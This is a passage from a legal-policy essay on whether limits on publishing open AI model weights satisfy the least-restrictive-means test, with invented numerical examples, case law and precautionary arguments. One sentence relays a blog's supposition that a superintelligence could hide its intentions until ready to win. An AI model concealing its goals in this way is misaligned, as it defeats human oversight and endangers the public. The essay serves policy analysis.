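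European judges also demand less proof about alternatives than American judges do. In *Commission v Italy* (2009), a case about motorcycle trailers, the Court of Justice held that a government must justify its restriction but need not prove that "no other conceivable measure" would work as well. Breyer made a similar point when he complained that no government can disprove "magic solutions". The difference matters most when tests of a safeguard are inconclusive. The developer could then publish the weights under *Ashcroft*, whereas under *Pfizer* the regulator could keep them private if it had assessed the risk properly and the danger was more than conjecture.

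## Where the courts' test and the safety argument differ

Judges who apply the least restrictive means requirement and people who worry about dangerous models both compare a restriction with its alternatives, but they can reach opposite answers from the same facts. Writing the requirement as a formula and trying it on some numbers helps show why.

### The requirement as a formula

Call the release limit R and a milder alternative A. Let B stand for the burden a measure places on speech, and H for the harm that remains while the measure is in force. Under strict scrutiny, R fails if there is an available A for which

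B(A) < B(R) and H(A) ≤ H(R).

The second condition is the "at least as effective" requirement. To keep the limit in place, the government must prove that H(A) is greater than H(R) for each plausible alternative the developer names.

A judge who applies the formula literally compares how much the limit and an alternative each burden speech and how much harm each leaves, but never weighs burden against harm. The limit fails if the alternative works exactly as well and burdens speech even slightly less. If the alternative leaves slightly more harm, the limit survives this part of the test, even if it stops a whole field of research. Supporters of the usual safety argument do weigh harm against burden. They multiply each possible harm by its probability, add up the results, and ask whether the limit reduces the total enough to justify its burdens.

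American judges have never settled which kind of comparison they are making, according to *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (Fallon, 2007), which finds three versions of the test in the Supreme Court's decisions. One permits restrictions only to avert a catastrophe or something close to it. Another is meant to expose improper motives. The most lenient weighs a restriction's benefits against its harms, giving slightly more weight to the protected right. A release limit reduces a risk without eliminating it, and Fallon thinks judges can't avoid balancing when they review laws of this kind, because they have to consider alternatives that burden rights less but also work less well.

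### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a release limit leaves an expected 10 units of harm a year. If the model is instead published with safeguards, there is an 80 percent chance that they hold and harm is also 10, and a 20 percent chance that they fail and harm is 60. Expected harm is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20, twice the harm under the limit.

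If the developer could correct a failure after one month, as it could with a closed model, a failure would mean one month at the yearly rate of 60 and eleven months at 10, or about 14.2 units in total. The average would fall to about 10.8.

Now suppose a foreign company publishes an equivalent model midway through the year, and from then on harm occurs at a yearly rate of 60 whatever the regulator does. The limit then protects people for only six months.

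| Situation | Harm under the limit | Average harm with a safeguarded release | Advantage of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can correct a failure | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| The developer corrects a failure after one month | 10 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Nobody can correct a failure, but a foreign equivalent arrives mid-year | 35 | 40 | 5 |

Each of the three advantages is the chance of failure (0.2) times the extra yearly harm a failure causes (50) times the number of years until somebody corrects the failure or the harm would have happened anyway. That time is one year in the top row, a month in the middle row and half a year in the last.

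Time matters as much as the quality of the safeguards. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as the British estimate suggests, the limit on a US model as good as the best closed ones would be worth between 3.3 and 5.8 units. It would be worth nothing if equally capable weights were already public. If no equivalent ever appeared, the situation supporters of limits fear, the expected loss would grow by 10 units every year.

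### How much protection counts as the aim

The formula can't be applied until somebody decides what H measures. If the government aims to keep expected harm at 10, even the correctable release fails, at 10.8. If it aims to avoid any year with 60 units of harm, the correctable release passes and the permanent one fails. If expected harm of 25 is acceptable, both pass. Whoever chooses the level of protection can therefore decide the case, as in the dispute over Brazil's tyre ban.

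Fallon describes this as a problem of how generally to state the government's interest. In a national security case, the interest could be security as a whole or only the improvement the challenged law would bring. He imagines a television programme that severely harms one child in 100,000, and a daytime ban that halves the danger. A court could say that protecting children is always a compelling interest, or it could ask whether reducing the risk by that amount is compelling. He found no clear answer in the Supreme Court's cases.

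It seems better to ask how much a limit reduces the danger. Otherwise, a government could cite an enormous danger, such as a pandemic, to defend a limit that hardly reduces it. In the example with a foreign equivalent, officials would have to explain why cutting harm from 40 to 35 justifies restricting speech. But a judge would then have to decide how much reduction in harm justifies a given restriction on speech. As Fallon recounts, strict scrutiny became popular with judges in the 1960s partly because it looked more disciplined than openly weighing interests in this way.

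A limit might also fail in court even when no milder measure would work as well. Fallon supposes, probably contrary to fact, that the wartime order excluding about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast prevented one act of sabotage that no other practical measure would have stopped. The order would then satisfy the formula while penalizing thousands of blameless people. Fallon found the Court's signals on such a case ambiguous. In a 1996 campaign finance case, Justice Thomas wrote that broad preventive controls are not justified just because the alternatives "are not completely effective". A release limit also restricts many harmless people to stop a few dangerous ones, so a developer could use this argument even after losing the comparison of harms. Fallon thinks, however, that even the strictest version of the test must leave room to prevent a true catastrophe.

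### Whether alternatives may be combined

A developer will want to define A as a package of safeguards. If a second safeguard also has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 4 percent and average harm drops from 20 to 12. A third such safeguard lowers it to 10.4. Adding more never brings average harm all the way down to 10, but it soon gets so close that no real study could measure the difference.

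This result depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. In the experiments on filtered biology data, all the defences failed against attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents. If one group of attackers can defeat every safeguard, a package of safeguards is no better than its strongest part, and average harm stays near 20. A government that wants to rebut the case for a package therefore has good reason to test it against a single skilled team.

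The Volokh Conspiracy's *When "less restrictive means" are more restrictive of other interests* raises the problem that a measure that restricts one interest less can restrict another more. For example, monitoring by cloud companies would spare developers but might discourage customers from asking political questions, so B should include the burden on customers' speech as well as on developers' speech.

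The number of possible packages of safeguards could also become unmanageable. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticize the assumption that an AI system is either open or closed, since a developer can open some components and not others. This range of options makes a compromise easier to find, but it also makes it harder for the government to show that no compromise would work. Five optional safeguards give 31 possible packages, and no agency could test them all against a ban. The practical solution is to have the developer name one package and require the government to rule out only that one. The *Ashcroft* majority took much the same approach when it considered the alternative that the challengers had proposed.

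### Who loses when the evidence is uncertain

In a civil trial, a judge normally decides disputed facts by asking what is more likely than not. In the example, the judge would find that the safeguards will hold, because the chance is 80 percent. On that finding, the safeguarded release leaves 10 units of harm, the same as the limit, so the limit fails the courts' test. But the expected harm from the same release is twice the expected harm under the limit.

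The second approach is better, because the government can try to prove a 20 percent chance of failure as a fact. Officials should ask the court to find how large the risk is, not whether the safeguards will work. This would not be a strange request. Fallon writes that judges who review measures against terrorism "must deal in probabilities", and Schauer, in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?*, describes many free-speech disputes in terms of probability. One of his examples is whether publishing instructions for a bomb raises the chance that somebody will build one.

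But testers have to estimate the 20 percent figure. Suppose they can say only that the chance of failure is between zero and 40 percent, so average harm is between 10 and 30. The developer would point out that the government has not ruled out the bottom of the range, where the two measures are equal, and that the tie in *Playboy* went to free expression. A cautious regulator would plan for the top of the range.

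Rare disasters widen this disagreement. A 1-in-50,000 chance of 500,000 units of harm adds 10 units to the average, as much as the failure in the example, but no series of tests could distinguish such a small chance from zero. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, "even existential ones". A government would therefore find it hardest to prove the harms that most trouble safety researchers. Judge Warren avoided this problem in *Progressive* only by leaving out the probabilities.

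### Whether a failed alternative can be corrected

The formula does not include time. This hardly mattered in *Ashcroft*, because a parent whose filter failed could install a better one the next day. A judge can account for permanence without changing the law by measuring H over a long enough period. If the parties argue only about the first month after a release, a permanent failure and a correctable one look the same.

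Permanent weights don't necessarily cause permanent harm, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay from August 2026, distinguishes dangers that society can wait to see before responding from those it can't. In its example of the first kind, criminals using open models to hack people would cause billions of dollars in damage, some lawsuits, and then a panic in which everyone bans open weights. Waiting would be foolish with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because it could hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

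The essay is probably right that society would survive a wave of hacking, but it makes the later ban sound more useful than it would be. The ban could stop only the next release, and defenders would have to correct the problem by repairing the software under attack. Waiting is much riskier in biology because there is no comparable repair.

### The case for precaution

The best-known argument for acting early against permanent harm comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that when regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor may pay for the right to decide after learning more. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes the payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information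 comes in.

The idea fits open weights well because a government that delays a release can still allow it later. Keeping that option means losing months of publication.

Sunstein argued separately for special precautions against catastrophes. He reasoned that people often fail to appreciate the expected harm from an enormous loss, that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future, and that sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. His main example was global warming, though he also discussed terrorism and genetically modified food.

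Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a disaster before acting may be too late with AI, and they cite two past delays. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, then the country's deadliest air accident, and Congress reformed financial regulation only after the Great Recession had pushed unemployment to 10 percent. The examples are fair, but in both cases the late response still did some good.

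### The free-speech reply

Defenders of free speech can answer that all publication is irreversible. Once people had read the Pentagon Papers, no court could have made them forget the contents. If irreversibility were enough to justify a prior restraint, the government could stop nearly any publication.

Sunstein concedes part of this in *Irreversibility* (2010), where he wrote that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time moves only forward. He therefore separated two meanings of the word, which can refer to the value of staying flexible or to the loss of something irreplaceable. Releasing open weights clearly reduces flexibility, but so does publishing a newspaper article. The difference has to come from the size and likelihood of the harm that follows, which the government would still have to show, because permanence makes a danger worse without proving that one exists.

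Delay can also cause irreversible harm. An article about a candidate is worth little after the election, and a researcher who waits a year for a model may never do the experiment. Collins, in a 2017 article in the *Hastings Constitutional Law Quarterly*, argues that judges should accept real and substantial risks as part of free speech. He calls a First Amendment without risk a contradiction in theory and "a formula for suppression" in practice. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect safety, but it gives judges no way to decide how much risk is too much, and Collins still allows real harm to count.

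The losses from suppression are also hard to see. If a limit stops somebody from finding a flaw in hospital software, nobody will know that the discovery was possible, whereas an attack aided by a published model will have victims and make headlines. In a related point, the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published says closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

This objection can change the result in the example, which assumed that open weights do nothing to reduce harm. Suppose outside researchers used them to halve the harm whether or not the safeguards held. The average harm from the safeguarded release would fall from 20 to 10, the same as under the limit, so the limit would fail strict scrutiny. Nobody has shown that open weights help this much. But a government that leaves the benefit out of its calculation assumes it is zero, which is probably wrong in cybersecurity.

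Keith Whittington, a Yale law professor, thinks confidence in a censor's judgement is often misplaced. Officials can misuse a power to block models, for instance to favour a friendly company. In *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law*, Vermeule (2012) observes that lawyers defend many constitutional rules as precautions against this sort of abuse. So both sides in the dispute over open weights are making precautionary arguments, one against an irreversible catastrophe and the other against a censorship power that officials would not give up.

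Neither fear can settle the matter by itself. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule prefers what he calls the "mature position", in which the decision maker considers all the relevant risks. Critics reply that decision makers have predictable biases, so a rule that leans one way is needed to correct them. He answers that the biases run in every direction, which seems right here. An agency that worries about blame will block too much, and a company with a model to sell will publish too much. Strict scrutiny corrects only for the agency's bias, by making the government prove its case.

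### Limits that expire, and other compromises

Several compromises would take permanence seriously without giving officials a general power to suppress.

A limit with an end date follows most directly from Sunstein's argument, since the reason to keep an option open is to learn something before using it. Suppose the regulator in the example delays publication for three months. If testing in that time shows for certain whether the safeguards hold, the regulator can release a sound model and keep blocking a bad one, and expected harm for the year stays at 10. If the tests catch only half of the failures, expected harm is 13.75. If nobody learns anything, it is 17.5, and the delay has only postponed the danger. A government that defends a temporary limit should therefore have to say what it will find out and how.

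The limit also has to expire automatically unless officials justify it again, so that the model can be published if doubt remains at the end of the period. A limit that lasts until officials choose to lift it is effectively a permanent ban, even if it includes a review. A six-month limit that does expire may still outlast a model's commercial life.

A capability threshold, which limits only models above a measured level of danger, spares most developers. It need not sort models perfectly. Mark and Scher cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule under strict scrutiny and said that narrow tailoring does not mean perfect tailoring. But the threshold has to move as public models improve, which brings back the problem of small marginal risks that add up.

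Before imposing a limit, an agency could be required to record which milder measures it considered, how much harm it expected under each, and why it rejected them. The National Environmental Policy Act already makes federal agencies discuss alternatives and irreversible commitments of resources before major projects, though it does not make them choose the least harmful project. Sunstein sees an implicit understanding of option value in the Act.

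This duty would require little work and would give judges better evidence than arguments invented after a lawsuit begins. In both *McCullen* and *TikTok*, it mattered whether the government had seriously tried other measures. Officials could fill the written record with weak alternatives only to reject them, but this would be harder if developers could add their own proposals before the decision. In an emergency, the agency could act at once and file the record within a few weeks.

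*Review as evidence changes.* Farahany describes a proposal by Daniel Ho, who thinks there is not enough evidence to justify either openness or closure. He would have developers and users report actual harms, much as doctors report the side effects of drugs, so that policymakers could stop guessing. These reports would help officials decide when to tighten or relax a limit. Because no company monitors the use of open weights, reports about them would be the least complete and would have to come mostly from victims or investigators. The reports would also miss the benefits lost while a model stays private. Testing the restricted model with a small group of outside researchers could supply some evidence of those benefits, and hosted models of similar ability could supply more.
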